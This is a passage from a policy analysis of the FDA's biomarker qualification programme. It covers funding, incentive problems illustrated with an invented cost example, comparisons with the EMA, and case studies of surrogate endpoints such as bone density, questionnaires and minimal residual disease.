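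In July 2025, five months before the qualification decision, the FDA allowed Entera Bio to run its pivotal trials with BMD as the endpoint, which is a little awkward for supporters of qualification. IFP objects that private negotiation over a biomarker already in the programme defeats the programme's purpose. That is a fair complaint about the process, but it doesn't make SABRE's work redundant. The team had already published its main results, and Entera, a small company, seems to have benefited from this pooled evidence before the FDA formally accepted it. Entera would have struggled to make the argument from its own data.

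SABRE had close to the best conditions for qualification. The biomarker was already familiar, the trials had already measured it, and it could serve a whole field in which companies had largely stopped developing drugs. Qualification still took twelve years, though more money would have shortened some of the work. Black said that extra staff to obtain and handle the data would have sped up the process. Qualifying a new biomarker could take much longer, because nobody has yet collected the data.

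### AIM-NASH and the programme's record

AIM-NASH, an AI tool made by PathAI, measures signs of disease in liver biopsies. It is for trials in metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH, formerly called NASH), in which fat builds up in the liver and inflames it. Pathologists usually grade these biopsies by eye, and two pathologists may grade the same sample differently. If several companies use the same qualified tool, their results should be easier to compare.

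The FDA qualified AIM-NASH in December 2025, after a five-year process. Michael Montalto, formerly PathAI's chief scientific officer and now at Amgen, blames the delay on long gaps between the stages and uncertainty about what the agency would accept as validation. Responsibility inside the FDA can also be unclear. Fakhouri told Pink Sheet that the drug centre may send submissions with AI components to the centre for medical devices, which eventually sends them back. Five years is especially long for software, because a better method may well appear before the FDA finishes reviewing the old one.

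Qualifications like these are rare. Collins and colleagues found that by 1 July 2025 the FDA had accepted 61 biomarker projects into the programme and qualified eight, the latest in 2018. About half of the 61 had not got past the letter of intent. By 1 January 2026 the FDA had also qualified AIM-NASH, BMD and the liver enzyme glutamate dehydrogenase, bringing the total to 11, and AgencyIQ still counted 11 in May.

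### Four tiers instead of one decision

Critics of the programme object that a requestor may spend years on a biomarker, with only the FDA's acceptance at earlier stages as encouragement, before receiving a single decision on the whole package. Lauren Oliva of Biogen complained at a briefing in June 2026 that this makes requestors risk all their work on one decision, according to Pink Sheet's *Tiered, Risk-Based Approach Could Increase US FDA Biomarker Qualification Utility*. Friends of Cancer Research proposes four levels of recognition instead.

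| Tier | Evidence required | What a sponsor could do with the biomarker |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool validation | The assay or device measures reliably and accurately | Collect data in trials and test whether the measurement is practical |
| 2. Exploratory recognition | The biology is plausible and early clinical data support it | Explore hypotheses and guide early decisions about a drug |
| 3. Development qualification | Clinical data link the biomarker to the outcome of interest | Select patients or monitor safety in many programmes, or use it as a surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict benefit within a specific programme |
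| 4. Full qualification | Strong analytical and clinical evidence supports use across programmes | Use it across programmes, including as a surrogate endpoint, without proving its value again |

Under the proposal, a requestor could enter at whichever tier its evidence supports, and different organisations could do different parts of the work. Rasika Kalamegham of Genentech pointed out at the briefing that the company that builds a measuring device can seldom show what the measurement means for patients. That company could take the device through tier 1 and leave the rest to clinical researchers.

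The tiers would also connect the two routes to acceptance. The FDA's reliance on a biomarker for a drug's accelerated approval would support placing that biomarker in tier 3. NfL might reach tier 3 because of the tofersen approval, at least for the same inherited form of ALS. Other developers would then have a public statement of what the FDA thought of the evidence and what was still missing.

This is a useful idea, but it could also keep weak evidence in use for longer. A tier 3 label could make a surrogate that correlates poorly with survival look better supported than it is. Montalto compared the tiers to accelerated approval, which normally comes with a duty to confirm the benefit. Under the white paper, however, a biomarker could remain in its tier "where appropriate". A time limit on tier 3, or a requirement to report new results, would make the tiers more like accelerated approval.

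Formal tiers would require Congress to amend Section 507. The white paper also suggests changes that the FDA could make under current law. The most practical one would address contexts of use that are too narrow. A requestor could describe in advance how it expects to extend the context, and agree with the FDA on the extra evidence each extension would need. Makers of AI-based medical devices can already plan software changes in a similar way. For BMD, such a plan might have specified the evidence needed to include men.

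### Qualifying the method separately

Fakhouri wants to divide the work differently. She argues that the programme confuses whether a tool measures what it should (analytical validation) with whether the measurement is informative about patients (clinical validation). In the fluoride example, DXA can measure a patient's bone density accurately even though the bones are still brittle.

Under her proposal, the FDA would qualify the measuring method once for all sponsors. Each sponsor would then show what the measurement means in the disease it is studying, which she expects to be "a much smaller step than doing everything from scratch". This is almost the reverse of the current system, in which the FDA qualifies the biomarker and leaves the assay to each sponsor.

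The proposal addresses the objection that sponsors waste effort proving the same technical points, and it suits tools such as AIM-NASH, where much of the doubt is about the measurement itself. The first tier of the Friends of Cancer Research scheme has the same purpose. The proposal would also help when technology changes. If a laboratory replaces an older genetic test with a newer one that detects the same thing, it has to show that the new test is accurate, but the earlier evidence about patients may still apply.

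For surrogate endpoints, separate qualification would help much less. The difficulty in SABRE's twelve-year effort was connecting changes in bone density to fractures, rather than showing that DXA scanners work. Fakhouri's proposal would return the job of making that connection to the individual sponsor, who is least able to do it alone. Her approach would therefore work well as an addition to the current programme, but not as a replacement for it.

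### Money from user fees

Drug companies pay the FDA fees under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), and in return the agency commits to performance goals for reviewing their applications. Qualification has targets too, but no dedicated funding. Collins and colleagues found that the FDA took a median of six months to review a letter of intent, against a target of three, and 14 months to review a qualification plan, against a target of six. At a meeting in December 2025, FDA representatives said that projects are delayed when staff shortages make experts from the review divisions unavailable. Several outside groups at the meeting asked the agency to fund qualification from user fees.

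Congress renews PDUFA every five years, and the next version, PDUFA VIII, would run from October 2027 to September 2032. The FDA and industry agreed on draft language about drug development tools in January 2026, which gave supporters of qualification reason for hope. But the full proposal, which the FDA released on 13 August (Eglovitch, *PDUFA VIII*, 2026), seems to offer the qualification programme rather little. The summary in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) mentions biomarker qualification only in a list of earlier efforts whose lessons the FDA will build into its routine work. Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) lists the main reports, workshops and guidance documents the FDA would have to produce, and none is about biomarker qualification.

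The proposal would also reduce base fee revenue by a net $48.3 million, but it reserves money to restore staffing to its fiscal year 2025 level, which could ease the shortage of experts. Neither law firm's account mentions a separate budget or deadlines for qualification.

Sponsors with a drug would do better under PDUFA VIII. It would continue a pilot scheme that gives companies extra advice on new endpoints for rare diseases, and would make these discussions a regular type of meeting from the 2030 fiscal year. The FDA could present endpoints from the scheme in guidance or at public workshops, which would spread some of the knowledge. But the pilot admits only endpoints linked to an active application to test a drug in people, which excludes a patient group that has a promising biomarker but no drug.

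None of this is final. The FDA has to send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, and the current law expires on 30 September 2027. *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce dated 14 October, was still urging Congress to renew the law in good time. Congress could also use the renewal bill to fund qualification or create the four tiers, since must-pass bills often attract other proposals.

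### The biomarker incubator

On 12 May 2026, the FDA announced a "biomarker incubator", in which its drug centre would collect data on a biomarker from many sources and analyse them itself, even if nobody is trying to qualify that biomarker. This addresses the complaint that the evidence is scattered and that no one is responsible for putting it together.

The pilot project concerns proteins in urine that can reveal kidney damage caused by a drug. It will add to a data repository at the Critical Path Institute, which helped get a panel of kidney biomarkers qualified in 2018. The FDA asked companies and academics for de-identified data on individual participants that they had not yet given to the agency or the institute. It also asked about their difficulties in using the biomarkers and barriers to sharing data.

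Kidney safety is a sensible place to begin. Almost any drug developer may need to detect kidney damage, and a company gives away less by sharing a safety measurement than by revealing how well its new drug works. Five of the 11 qualifications so far are for safety biomarkers. The FDA also has an advantage over SABRE because sponsors have already submitted some of the relevant data to the agency.

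But companies contribute new data voluntarily, and the incubator gives them no obvious reward for it. The incubator also needs staff. Janet Woodcock, the former senior FDA official, said in early 2026 that after the agency's heavy staff losses, patient groups, professional bodies and industry would have to lead biomarker development for the next few years. If she is right, the incubator may depend on the Critical Path Institute and similar organisations for much of the work, and they will need funding.

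## Why sponsors rarely seek public qualification

Patient groups and research institutes often lack the money to qualify a biomarker. Drug companies have it but seldom apply on their own. People who know the FDA's programme give three explanations. A company has little reason to pay for a tool that its competitors can then use for free. The process is slow and understaffed. For many biomarkers, nobody has yet produced the evidence qualification requires.

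Each explanation calls for a different remedy. More reviewers would shorten the wait but would not make a company more willing to pay for qualification work that its competitors could also use. A financial reward might attract companies, but a poor biomarker would still predict poorly.

### An invented example

Suppose 15 drug programmes in an industry could all use the same new biomarker. The figures here are invented. The biomarker saves each programme $10 million by making its trials smaller or shorter. A sponsor that seeks product-specific acceptance spends $4 million on evidence for each drug. Qualification costs $20 million once, and every programme can then use the biomarker at no further cost, but waiting for the decision cuts each programme's saving to $9 million.

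| Route | Sponsor with 2 programmes | Industry with 15 programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Product-specific acceptance | 2 × (10 − 4) = 12 | 15 × (10 − 4) = 90 |
| Qualification, and this sponsor pays | (2 × 9) − 20 = −2 | (15 × 9) − 20 = 115 |
| Qualification, and another company pays | 2 × 9 = 18 | (15 × 9) − 20 = 115 |

The industry as a whole would gain 25 by choosing qualification. But a sponsor with two programmes loses 2 if it alone pays for qualification, and it gives up the 12 it could have had from the product-specific route. The owners of the other 13 programmes gain 117 in total without spending anything. Each company therefore does best if another pays, which economists call free-riding. If they all wait, nobody qualifies the biomarker and the industry's total stays at 90.

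Paying for qualification alone would be the better choice only for a company with at least seven of the 15 programmes. Sharing the cost is more realistic. If the owners split the 20 equally across all 15 programmes, the sponsor with two pays about 2.7 and keeps 15.3, which is more than it would get from the product-specific route. But it could get 18 by staying out while the others paid. A consortium can survive some owners staying out, but once its members have fewer than seven programmes between them, they would do better to give up on qualification.

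The example assumes that every programme benefits equally, that the FDA accepts the tool on both routes, and that companies don't mind helping their competitors. Qualification looks worse if a sponsor would rather keep an advantage over its rivals, if the project might fail, or if the delay is longer. If the delay cut the saving below about 7.3 per programme, qualification would leave even the industry as a whole worse off than the product-specific route. But a faster FDA would not solve the lone sponsor's problem, because even with no delay the sponsor would save 20 and spend 20, for a net gain of zero.

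The most important assumption is that each drug has to start from scratch on the product-specific route. If the first acceptance instead helps later drugs, so that each of the other 14 programmes spends only 1 on evidence, the industry gets 132 from the product-specific route, more than the 115 from qualification. The two routes are equal when later programmes spend about 2.2 each. Sponsors still have some reason to wait for someone else to go first, because a sponsor with two programmes gets 15 if it goes first and 18 if it follows. But the industry no longer loses anything by avoiding qualification.

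### Who applies

The FDA's list of applicants roughly matches what the example would predict. *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?* (Yang, Bousnina and colleagues, 2025) examined the 86 clinical outcome assessments in the qualification programme as of October 2024. Public-private partnerships had submitted 37 of them, academic groups 36 and the private sector 13. The Critical Path Institute alone had submitted 19. It also submitted four of the seven assessments that the FDA had qualified by then. The research firm Evidera submitted two of the others, and the cardiologist John Spertus submitted one.

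Companies do more than these numbers show, because they also belong to partnerships and help pay for them. This is what one would expect if companies were willing to share the cost but not bear it alone.

But the list doesn't prove that free-riding is the reason. Universities and patient groups usually have no drug of their own, so they would make up many of the applicants to a public programme even if companies weren't worried about competitors free-riding. Questionnaires may also attract different applicants than blood tests or scans do.

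Qualification may also be worth less to a company than the example assumes. Yang and colleagues report that the FDA qualified all seven assessments for exploratory use and asked for more work on how well they work as measures, so a sponsor could not assume that the FDA would accept any of them as the main endpoint of a trial. Companies also doubt that FDA reviewers will honour a qualification when they review a drug application, according to the Friends of Cancer Research white paper.

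Companies that sell drug development tools have a different problem. At a Friends of Cancer Research meeting in February 2026, which Pink Sheet covered, Montalto said that developing such tools is the business of diagnostic and technology companies, not drug sponsors. Toolmakers want other companies to use their products, so free-riding matters less to them if they can charge those users. But they may wait five years for a decision, as PathAI did with AIM-NASH, with no assurance that anyone will still want the tool. Fakhouri added that small technology companies and academic groups don't want to publish information they regard as proprietary.

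### What companies told their trade associations

The industry's own survey provides little information about incentives. *Industry perspectives on biomarker qualification* (Lavezzari and Womack, 2015) reports answers from 24 companies in April 2014. Two trade associations, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America and the Biotechnology Industry Organization, paid for the survey of about 300 items and designed it with consultants. Companies rated how complex various biomarkers would be to qualify and how much each would improve drug development. They also chose the most useful contexts of use and the evidence they thought sufficient for each.

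Most kinds of biomarker scored high on both benefit and complexity, and none combined a high benefit with low complexity. For some, including markers of acute liver and kidney damage, companies rated regulatory complexity as a bigger obstacle than the science or technology. Companies saw little need for others. They thought, for instance, that good markers of blood damage already existed, and that pancreatic damage was too rare to justify new ones. So some biomarkers may remain unqualified simply because few people want them.

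The answers fit the complaint that the process is difficult. They may also fit the complaint about evidence, since companies may find a process complex when they don't know how much evidence is enough. Lavezzari and Womack found that companies broadly agreed on the kinds of evidence that particular uses require, and argued that clear standards were possible.

But the published account includes no questions about who should pay for qualification, whether a company would share confidential data, or whether it would rather let a competitor go first. A company could rate a biomarker very useful without intending to pay to qualify it. The trade associations also had an interest in drawing attention to obstacles that the FDA could remove.

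### Attempts to change the incentive

According to Pink Sheet, John Stone, who helped to develop the 21st Century Cures Act as a congressional staffer, said at the February 2026 meeting that earlier versions of the Act included a separate proprietary route alongside the public one. Industry favoured the proprietary route, but the FDA opposed it because of the resources it would need. After it was dropped from the bill, Stone recalled, "the excitement went away a little bit".

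Stone recalls that companies wanted the version that gave them more control, which supports the view that incentives matter. But this is one participant's account, and nobody can observe how many companies would have used the route. The account also shows how a staff shortage can weaken incentives, because the FDA's concern about resources helped remove the option companies preferred.

The effect would have depended on the terms. In the invented example, letting the sponsor keep its evidence secret would not be enough to make it fund qualification, because it would still spend 20 to save 18. Each of the other 13 programmes gets 9 with a qualified biomarker and 6 without one, so it should be willing to pay up to 3. If the sponsor could charge them, a fee of just over 1 per programme would make qualification better for it than the product-specific route. But the sponsor might charge a direct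 competitor too much or refuse it access, so a regulator would probably have to set conditions on access.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) now has conditions of this kind. According to EMA's *Qualification of novel methodologies (QoNM) for medicinal product development* (2026), the agency can qualify a proprietary method if drug developers in general will be able to obtain it. It publishes the evidence that the method is valid but takes account of commercial confidentiality, and later users may need an arrangement with the owner. This seems a reasonable compromise for software or a patented test, but it would help less with a biomarker such as bone density, which nobody owns.

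*Exclusive Drug Labeling Rights as a New Incentive*, a 2018 law journal article, proposes a different reward. A sponsor that qualified a companion biomarker (one paired with a particular drug) would get the exclusive right to include it on a drug label. Competitors whose drugs relied on the biomarker for safety or effectiveness would have to wait for approval of their labels and could not sell those drugs in the meantime.

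The article rejects the simpler reward of giving any drug paired with such a biomarker a longer period without competition. Companies could collect that reward by attaching a useless biomarker to a drug and testing the drug in a needlessly narrow group of patients. With an exclusive right to the label, a sponsor would gain nothing unless other companies wanted to use the biomarker.

The same feature makes the reward largest when the delay does the most harm. If many companies want to use a biomarker, many drugs have to wait, and some may be better than the first drug. The scheme also undermines the purpose of qualification, which is to let everyone use the tool.

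It would also reward the wrong biomarkers. Companion biomarkers, like the EGFR test in lung cancer, are often specific to certain drugs, and sponsors already have good reason to develop them through the product-specific route. Pooled evidence would be more useful for a surrogate endpoint or a marker of kidney damage, but neither need appear on a label as a companion to any drug. A patient group or university without a drug would have no label on which to use the right, so it would benefit only if it could sell the right to a company.

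### How much of the delay is the FDA's?

FDA reviews are slow. Yang and colleagues found that the agency took an average of 3.6 months to review a letter of intent for a clinical outcome assessment, 8.4 months for a qualification plan and 12.5 months for a full package, against targets of three, six and ten months. Almost half of the reviews were late. The targets exclude the completeness check, which took an average of 76 days for qualification plans.

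The variation in review times may trouble companies more than the averages. The FDA answered one letter of intent in under two months and another in more than 11. One qualification plan took 23 months. A company can plan a trial around a long delay of known length, but it can't easily plan around a range this wide.

Still, reviews account for only part of the time, since the three average review times add up to about two years and qualification took six years on average. The comparison is rough, because all seven qualified assessments entered the programme before the 2016 Act, while the review times come largely from later submissions. But much of the remaining time probably went on collecting data and preparing the next submission. The FDA may be responsible for some of that time too, since applicants who don't know what the agency wants will take longer to prepare.

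### The European comparison

If the FDA's staffing were the main reason companies stay away, they should be more willing to apply to an agency that charges for this work. EMA has run a voluntary, fee-charging qualification procedure since 2008. EMA's *Overview of comments received on draft guidance document on qualification of biomarkers* (2009) put the full fee at 72,800 euros, with a 90 per cent reduction for small and medium-sized companies.

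EMA also gives applicants more privacy. If the evidence is not yet good enough, the agency can give the applicant confidential advice on what to do next. If it is, the agency publishes a draft opinion for comment and then a final one that any developer can rely on. In its 2009 replies to companies, EMA said that an unsuccessful request for an opinion would become unpublished advice, and that it would publish nothing without the applicant's consent. A company could fail in private, unlike one that applies to the FDA under Section 507. The 2026 guidance reduces this privacy slightly, because EMA will now publish high-level information about requests for advice.

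Europe has fees and confidentiality in place, but its record isn't much better than America's. Bakker, Hendrikse and colleagues (2022), in *Biomarker Qualification at the European Medicines Agency*, identified 86 biomarker procedures that started between 2008 and 2020. Thirteen of them, or 15 per cent, led to qualified biomarkers. The American count by Collins and colleagues was eight out of 61, or 13 per cent. The denominators differ, because the European figure includes requests for advice and the American one includes many projects still under way.

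Companies were more active in Europe, at least at first. *Biomarkers in Medicines Development* (Hendrikse, Llinares Garcia and colleagues, 2022) counts somewhat differently and finds 77 procedures over the same period, with nine favourable opinions. Companies started 36 of them, and consortia and foundations started the other 41. Confidentiality may have helped attract companies, but 20 of their 36 procedures concerned a specific drug programme, so they were often using the procedure for their own products.

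Companies also tended not to return for follow-up procedures, requesting only three of the 18. Bakker and colleagues likewise found that applications shifted over time from single companies towards consortia.

Many companies seem to have preferred EMA's scientific advice, which is confidential and product-specific. Hendrikse and colleagues looked at 41 early meetings about biomarkers between developers and EMA's Innovation Task Force, and could link at least 12 to a later formal procedure. About half of these applicants chose scientific advice, although agency staff had pointed them towards qualification. All those who chose advice were companies, while most of the meetings that led to qualification procedures were with publicly supported consortia.

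The numbers are small, and *Methodological Insights on Biomarker‐Based Patient Selection* says only that companies "presumably" choose scientific advice more often than qualification. Even in scientific advice, sponsors asked dedicated questions about predictive or prognostic biomarkers in only 45 of the 212 procedures that mentioned them.

Companies do sometimes complete qualification. *Innovative research methodologies in the EU regulatory framework* counts 27 favourable opinions for all kinds of method between 2008 and 2023, of which 11 went to for-profit applicants and 16 to non-profit ones. Companies received a substantial share, so free-riding does not always stop them.

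Bristol Myers Squibb's experience illustrates both the motive to apply and the benefit to others. In 2011 and 2012, the company obtained three EMA opinions on using spinal fluid proteins and amyloid brain scans as biomarkers to choose patients for trials of its Alzheimer's drug avagacestat. It abandoned the drug in November 2012 after disappointing trials. Hendrikse and colleagues later found 26 trials that had started after the opinions and used the spinal fluid proteins to select patients.

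So a company with a drug at stake may pay for qualification, and other developers may benefit even after the drug has failed. But the opinions may not have caused all of the later use. Only six of the 28 trials that used the proteins combined them in the way EMA had qualified, and two of those six had started before the opinions. Researchers might also have used the proteins without the opinions.

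The European record makes it unlikely that FDA staffing is the main reason companies rarely seek public qualification. It doesn't rule staffing out, because a fee doesn't guarantee enough reviewers and may deter some applicants. Many companies also sell drugs in both markets, so an EMA opinion is worth less to them if the FDA has not accepted the same tool. But the user fees that outside groups wanted from PDUFA VIII would probably have done more to speed up existing projects than to attract new companies.

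### Woodcock's reply

Woodcock thinks critics of the FDA underestimate how much evidence is missing. According to Friends of Cancer Research's *Meeting Recap*, she objected at the February 2026 meeting to the idea that pressure on the agency would lead it to accept new technologies automatically. She said that basing a regulatory decision on a new tool requires substantial evidence, which is expensive and hard to produce. Different versions of a tool give different results, trials collect data in incompatible ways, and studies to validate a biomarker cost a lot. She wants more funding for this work, possibly from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research.

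The European findings support Woodcock, even though she might be expected to defend the FDA as a former head of its drug centre. Bakker and colleagues report that EMA raised issues about the properties of the biomarker in 79 per cent of procedures, validation of the assay in 77 per cent, and the context of use or the rationale in 54 per cent. *Identifying and overcoming challenges in the EMA’s qualification of novel methodologies* also found weaknesses in how applicants described the context of use and planned to validate their methods. With better guidance, applicants could fix a badly written context of use, but they would still need to produce any missing data.

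These figures cover only applicants, so they don't show why other companies never applied. But they suggest that many projects would have struggled even with an efficient regulator.

The Innovative Medicines Initiative, an EU public-private partnership that funds health research, is an even better test of whether public money leads to qualification. Its funding reduced the need for any single company to pay for a shared tool, and several of its projects aimed at qualification. But Hendrikse and colleagues reported in 2022 that none had produced a qualified biomarker. They suggest that the projects, which typically lasted five or six years, may have been too short for complex validation work, and that some consulted regulators too late.

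Even a large effort can leave gaps in the evidence for a tool, as with circulating tumour DNA. The ctMoniTR project pooled data from more than 20 cancer trials and found that patients whose tumour DNA fell during treatment tended to live longer. But across the trials, a drug's effect on tumour DNA was at first only weakly correlated with its effect on overall survival.

The researchers attribute the weak correlation with overall survival largely to crossover. Doctors may switch patients in a comparison group to the new drug when their cancer grows, which reduces the difference in survival between the groups. This is plausible, and clearance of tumour DNA did correlate well with progression-free survival (R² of about 0.77). Researchers in the field generally look for an R² of about 0.7, with a confidence interval that stays above 0.5. But the crossover explanation is not evidence that clearance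 correlates strongly with overall survival.

Researchers want new trials to measure tumour DNA at agreed times with comparable assays to get better evidence. Paz Vellanki of the FDA encouraged sponsors to make this measurement a secondary endpoint, specified before the trial starts, instead of an exploratory one. That would produce more complete data, but it would also commit the sponsor to an endpoint that might make its drug look bad.

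Sponsors are reluctant to do this. According to Pink Sheet, Montalto said at the same meeting that clinical teams worry the data could count against them, even when the technology is still exploratory. Even a small risk can matter. In the invented example, if a drug is worth 1,000 and adding the biomarker creates a 1 per cent chance of losing its approval, the expected loss is 10, the full amount the biomarker saves.

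The fear may be exaggerated, because biomarker results can also help a drug. Tofersen failed on its clinical endpoint but still won approval because it lowered NfL. But a sponsor that expects its drug to succeed on the usual endpoints has little to gain from an extra measurement, which could weaken the drug's case.

Missing evidence and weak incentives are therefore partly the same problem. The data needed to qualify a biomarker have to come from trials that companies control, and a company takes a private risk when it collects or shares them. Money alone won't remove that risk. SABRE cost only about $2 million, which a large drug company could easily have paid, but no company could have produced the same result without its competitors' trial data.

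Montalto wants assurances that sponsors can use new technology in a trial without having it "backfire on them". The FDA could promise not to treat a poor result on an unproven biomarker as evidence that a drug doesn't work, but it could hardly promise to ignore a result that suggested the drug was causing harm.

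## Whether acceptance carries over to later drugs

In the invented example, the better route depended on how much a second company has to spend on evidence for a biomarker that a first company has already got accepted. Qualification can save the industry money only if that cost is high and reviewers honour the qualification. Past approvals give some evidence on both points.

### Seven qualified questionnaires

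Yang and colleagues searched the FDA's published reviews of approved drugs for the names of the seven clinical outcome assessments that the agency had qualified by October 2024. They also checked drug labels. Most of the authors work at Genentech, which would gain from a more useful qualification programme.

All seven are questionnaires or diaries that patients fill in. Three appeared in approvals, for 11 medicines in total. None was the primary endpoint of a trial, and only one appeared on drug labels. The other four, for asthma, lung cancer, depression and irritable bowel syndrome, did not appear in any approvals.

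The absence of those four is weaker evidence than it seems, because the FDA qualified them between November 2017 and December 2020, and a company that built a trial around one of them might easily not have had an approved drug by 2024. The search also misses trials that are still running and drugs that failed. The tools the search did find are more informative, because one can follow them from drug to drug.

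The Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire (KCCQ) asks people with heart failure about their symptoms, their physical and social limitations, and their quality of life. It dates from 2000, and the FDA qualified it in April 2020, a little over four years after John Spertus submitted it. The table shows how sponsors used it. A secondary endpoint is an additional outcome that can support a claim on the label, while an exploratory endpoint is mainly for learning.

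| Drug | Year | Role of the KCCQ |
|---|---|---|
| Eplerenone | 2003 | Additional measure of efficacy |
| Ivabradine | 2015 | Secondary endpoint |
| Sacubitril/valsartan | 2015 | Exploratory |
| Tafamidis | 2019 | Secondary endpoint, on the label |
| Dapagliflozin | 2020 | Secondary endpoint |
| Vericiguat | 2021 | Exploratory |
| Empagliflozin | 2022 | Exploratory |
| Mavacamten | 2022 | Secondary endpoint, on the label |
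| Sotagliflozin | 2023 | Secondary endpoint, on the label |

In this list, the KCCQ played much the same role before and after the FDA qualified it in 2020, and it had already appeared in one label by then. Reviewers had known the questionnaire for years, so they probably learned little from its qualification. Qualification may have shortened some later meetings with sponsors, but approval documents wouldn't show that.

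The FDA's centre for medical devices, which runs its own qualification programme, went further by qualifying the KCCQ as a primary or secondary endpoint for device trials, including pivotal ones. It also promises to accept a qualified tool for the same context of use without reassessing its suitability. This difference suggests that the drug centre's more cautious wording was partly a matter of policy, although the two centres review different products and may have wanted different things from the questionnaire.

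### The lung-disease diary

EXACT, a symptom diary for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), seems to have fared worse. The FDA qualified it in January 2014 to measure symptoms of acute bacterial flare-ups of chronic bronchitis in these patients. It was later an exploratory endpoint for two COPD drugs, which Yang and colleagues date to 2017 and 2019, and a secondary endpoint for a third in 2020.

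The sponsor of the 2019 drug, a combination of aclidinium and formoterol, asked to use EXACT as a secondary endpoint. The FDA replied that EXACT was best used as an exploratory endpoint "at this time", and that symptom questionnaires are generally unreliable in patients with moderate to severe disease. The labels of all three drugs instead report results from St George's Respiratory Questionnaire, which the FDA had not qualified.

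The reviewers could have refused without reopening the earlier decision, although this looks like what companies fear, a review division ignoring a qualification. Yang and colleagues say in two places that the FDA's advice concerned EXACT, and in a third that it concerned E-RS, another qualified COPD questionnaire. If it was EXACT, the sponsor may have wanted to go beyond the context of use, since the drug was for COPD in general and the qualification covered bacterial flare-ups. If it was E-RS, the patients fitted the context of use, but the FDA had qualified that tool only for exploratory use.

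The reason they gave is harder to defend. St George's is also a questionnaire that patients fill in, so a general doubt about such questionnaires in sicker patients should have counted against it too. If the FDA had that doubt, it should have raised it while deciding whether to qualify a symptom questionnaire for COPD.

### Qualified for exploratory use

A defender of the programme can reply that the FDA's letters qualified all seven tools only for exploratory use. If a tool later serves as an exploratory or secondary endpoint, reviewers have accepted it for everything its letter covered. On this view, Yang and colleagues have shown only that the qualifications were limited.

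This is a good defence of the reviewers, but it does little to defend the programme. A sponsor can generally include an exploratory measure that hasn't been qualified in a trial, so the applicants waited years for permission that later sponsors hardly needed. The wording also fits badly with how the FDA itself describes qualification, as a finding that an assessment is well defined and reliable enough for the trials that support approval.

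The FDA's guidance lets the original applicant submit new data and lets anyone else start with a letter of intent, but it does not explain how a tool qualified for exploratory use could become an accepted primary or secondary endpoint. The FDA has not updated any of the seven letters, even though the KCCQ had supported several more drugs by 2023.

The FDA can write a stronger decision when it has the evidence, as it did for bone mineral density (BMD). A trial planned around that decision needs two years of follow-up, so no one will know for some time whether reviewers honour it. Friends of Cancer Research wants the agency to confirm that reviewers should not re-examine the underlying evidence when a sponsor stays within the context of use. It suggests the plainer letters from the FDA's device centre as a model.

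### The table of surrogate endpoints

The FDA's public table is the closest thing to a list of precedents for surrogates that nobody has qualified, but many of its entries are too narrow to help a company with a different kind of drug.

For example, the table has two entries for Fabry disease, an inherited condition in which a fatty substance builds up in cells, including kidney cells. For drugs that replace the missing enzyme, complete or nearly complete clearance of the deposits from small blood vessels in the kidney can support ordinary approval. For a drug that helps the patient's own enzyme work, a reduction in the deposits can support only accelerated approval, and pathologists score the biopsies by a different method. A company with a third kind of drug would learn from these entries that the FDA considers the deposits relevant, but not how large a reduction it would have to show.

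Other entries are broad. Response rate appears as "mechanism agnostic" for dozens of cancers. Precedents in cancer carry over, since about two-thirds of the 194 approvals counted earlier reused a surrogate that the FDA had already accepted for the same type of cancer.

In the osteoporosis entries, acceptance carries over in a more limited way. A company can use BMD as the endpoint in men, or in people whose osteoporosis comes from steroid treatment, once its drug has been shown to prevent spine fractures in postmenopausal women. Acceptance of BMD therefore extended to new groups of patients taking the same drug, but each new drug first had to be shown to prevent fractures. As of late 2026, the table did not reflect the qualification decision of December 2025 and still listed only spine fractures for postmenopausal women. A company that wins approval in women on BMD alone would not meet the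 table's condition for using BMD in men.

The table also has no entry for neurofilament light chain in ALS, although the FDA approved tofersen on the basis of that marker in 2023. More seriously, it gives no evidence for any entry. The epidemiologist Joshua Wallach told MDedge, a medical news site, that "a key column is missing", namely the FDA's basis for accepting each surrogate.

*Confirming Hope*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, makes the same complaint about the table, which it says contains more than 200 surrogates. It argues that drug developers treat a listed surrogate as accepted, however weak the evidence. The memo cites a review of 15 validation studies of cancer surrogates in which only one study found a strong correlation with overall survival. It recommends that the FDA summarise the evidence for each entry, re-examine the entries every year, and remove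 those that fail.

Its best example is dystrophin, a muscle protein that is deficient in boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In 2016 the FDA granted accelerated approval to eteplirsen based on a small trial in which the drug slightly raised dystrophin. The agency's advisory committee and scientific staff had recommended against approval. The FDA then approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate. When the memo appeared, no completed study had confirmed a clinical benefit.

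Treating the four drugs alike was reasonable because they work in similar ways. But if the first decision was wrong, the other three probably were too. The FDA's policy of dropping surrogates after failed trials can't help until the trials finish.

### Minimal residual disease in multiple myeloma

Multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells in the bone marrow, shows how a surrogate can become usable for many drugs without formal qualification. For years the FDA granted accelerated approval to myeloma drugs on the basis of response rate. The drugs then improved so much that response rate stopped being useful. According to the FDA's draft guidance *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (2026), new treatments produce a response in more than 60 to 70 per cent of patients whose disease has returned or resisted earlier treatment, and in about 90 per cent of newly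 diagnosed patients. A trial might have to be impossibly large to show that a new drug does better. Showing that a drug extends survival is also slow, because newly diagnosed patients now typically live for seven to ten years.

Minimal residual disease (MRD) is cancer that remains after treatment even though the usual tests no longer find any. Laboratories look for it in bone marrow with methods sensitive enough to detect one cancer cell among 100,000 normal ones. Patients with no detectable MRD tend to do better, but that alone doesn't make MRD a good surrogate endpoint.

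Several research groups therefore pooled data from clinical trials to examine how MRD relates to progression-free and overall survival. The FDA ran its own pooled analysis of data that sponsors had submitted. On 12 April 2024 it took the results to its oncology advisory committee, whose members agreed unanimously that MRD was acceptable as an endpoint for accelerated approval in myeloma.

The draft guidance followed in January 2026. It has much the same content as a context of use:

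- The endpoint is the share of patients who have a complete response and no detectable MRD. The standard threshold is one cancer cell in 100,000, and a sponsor that wants another has to justify it.
- The FDA prefers randomised trials, which can continue after the MRD analysis to measure progression and survival.
- There isn't enough evidence to use MRD in trials of maintenance treatment, in early conditions such as smouldering myeloma, or in disease outside the bone marrow.
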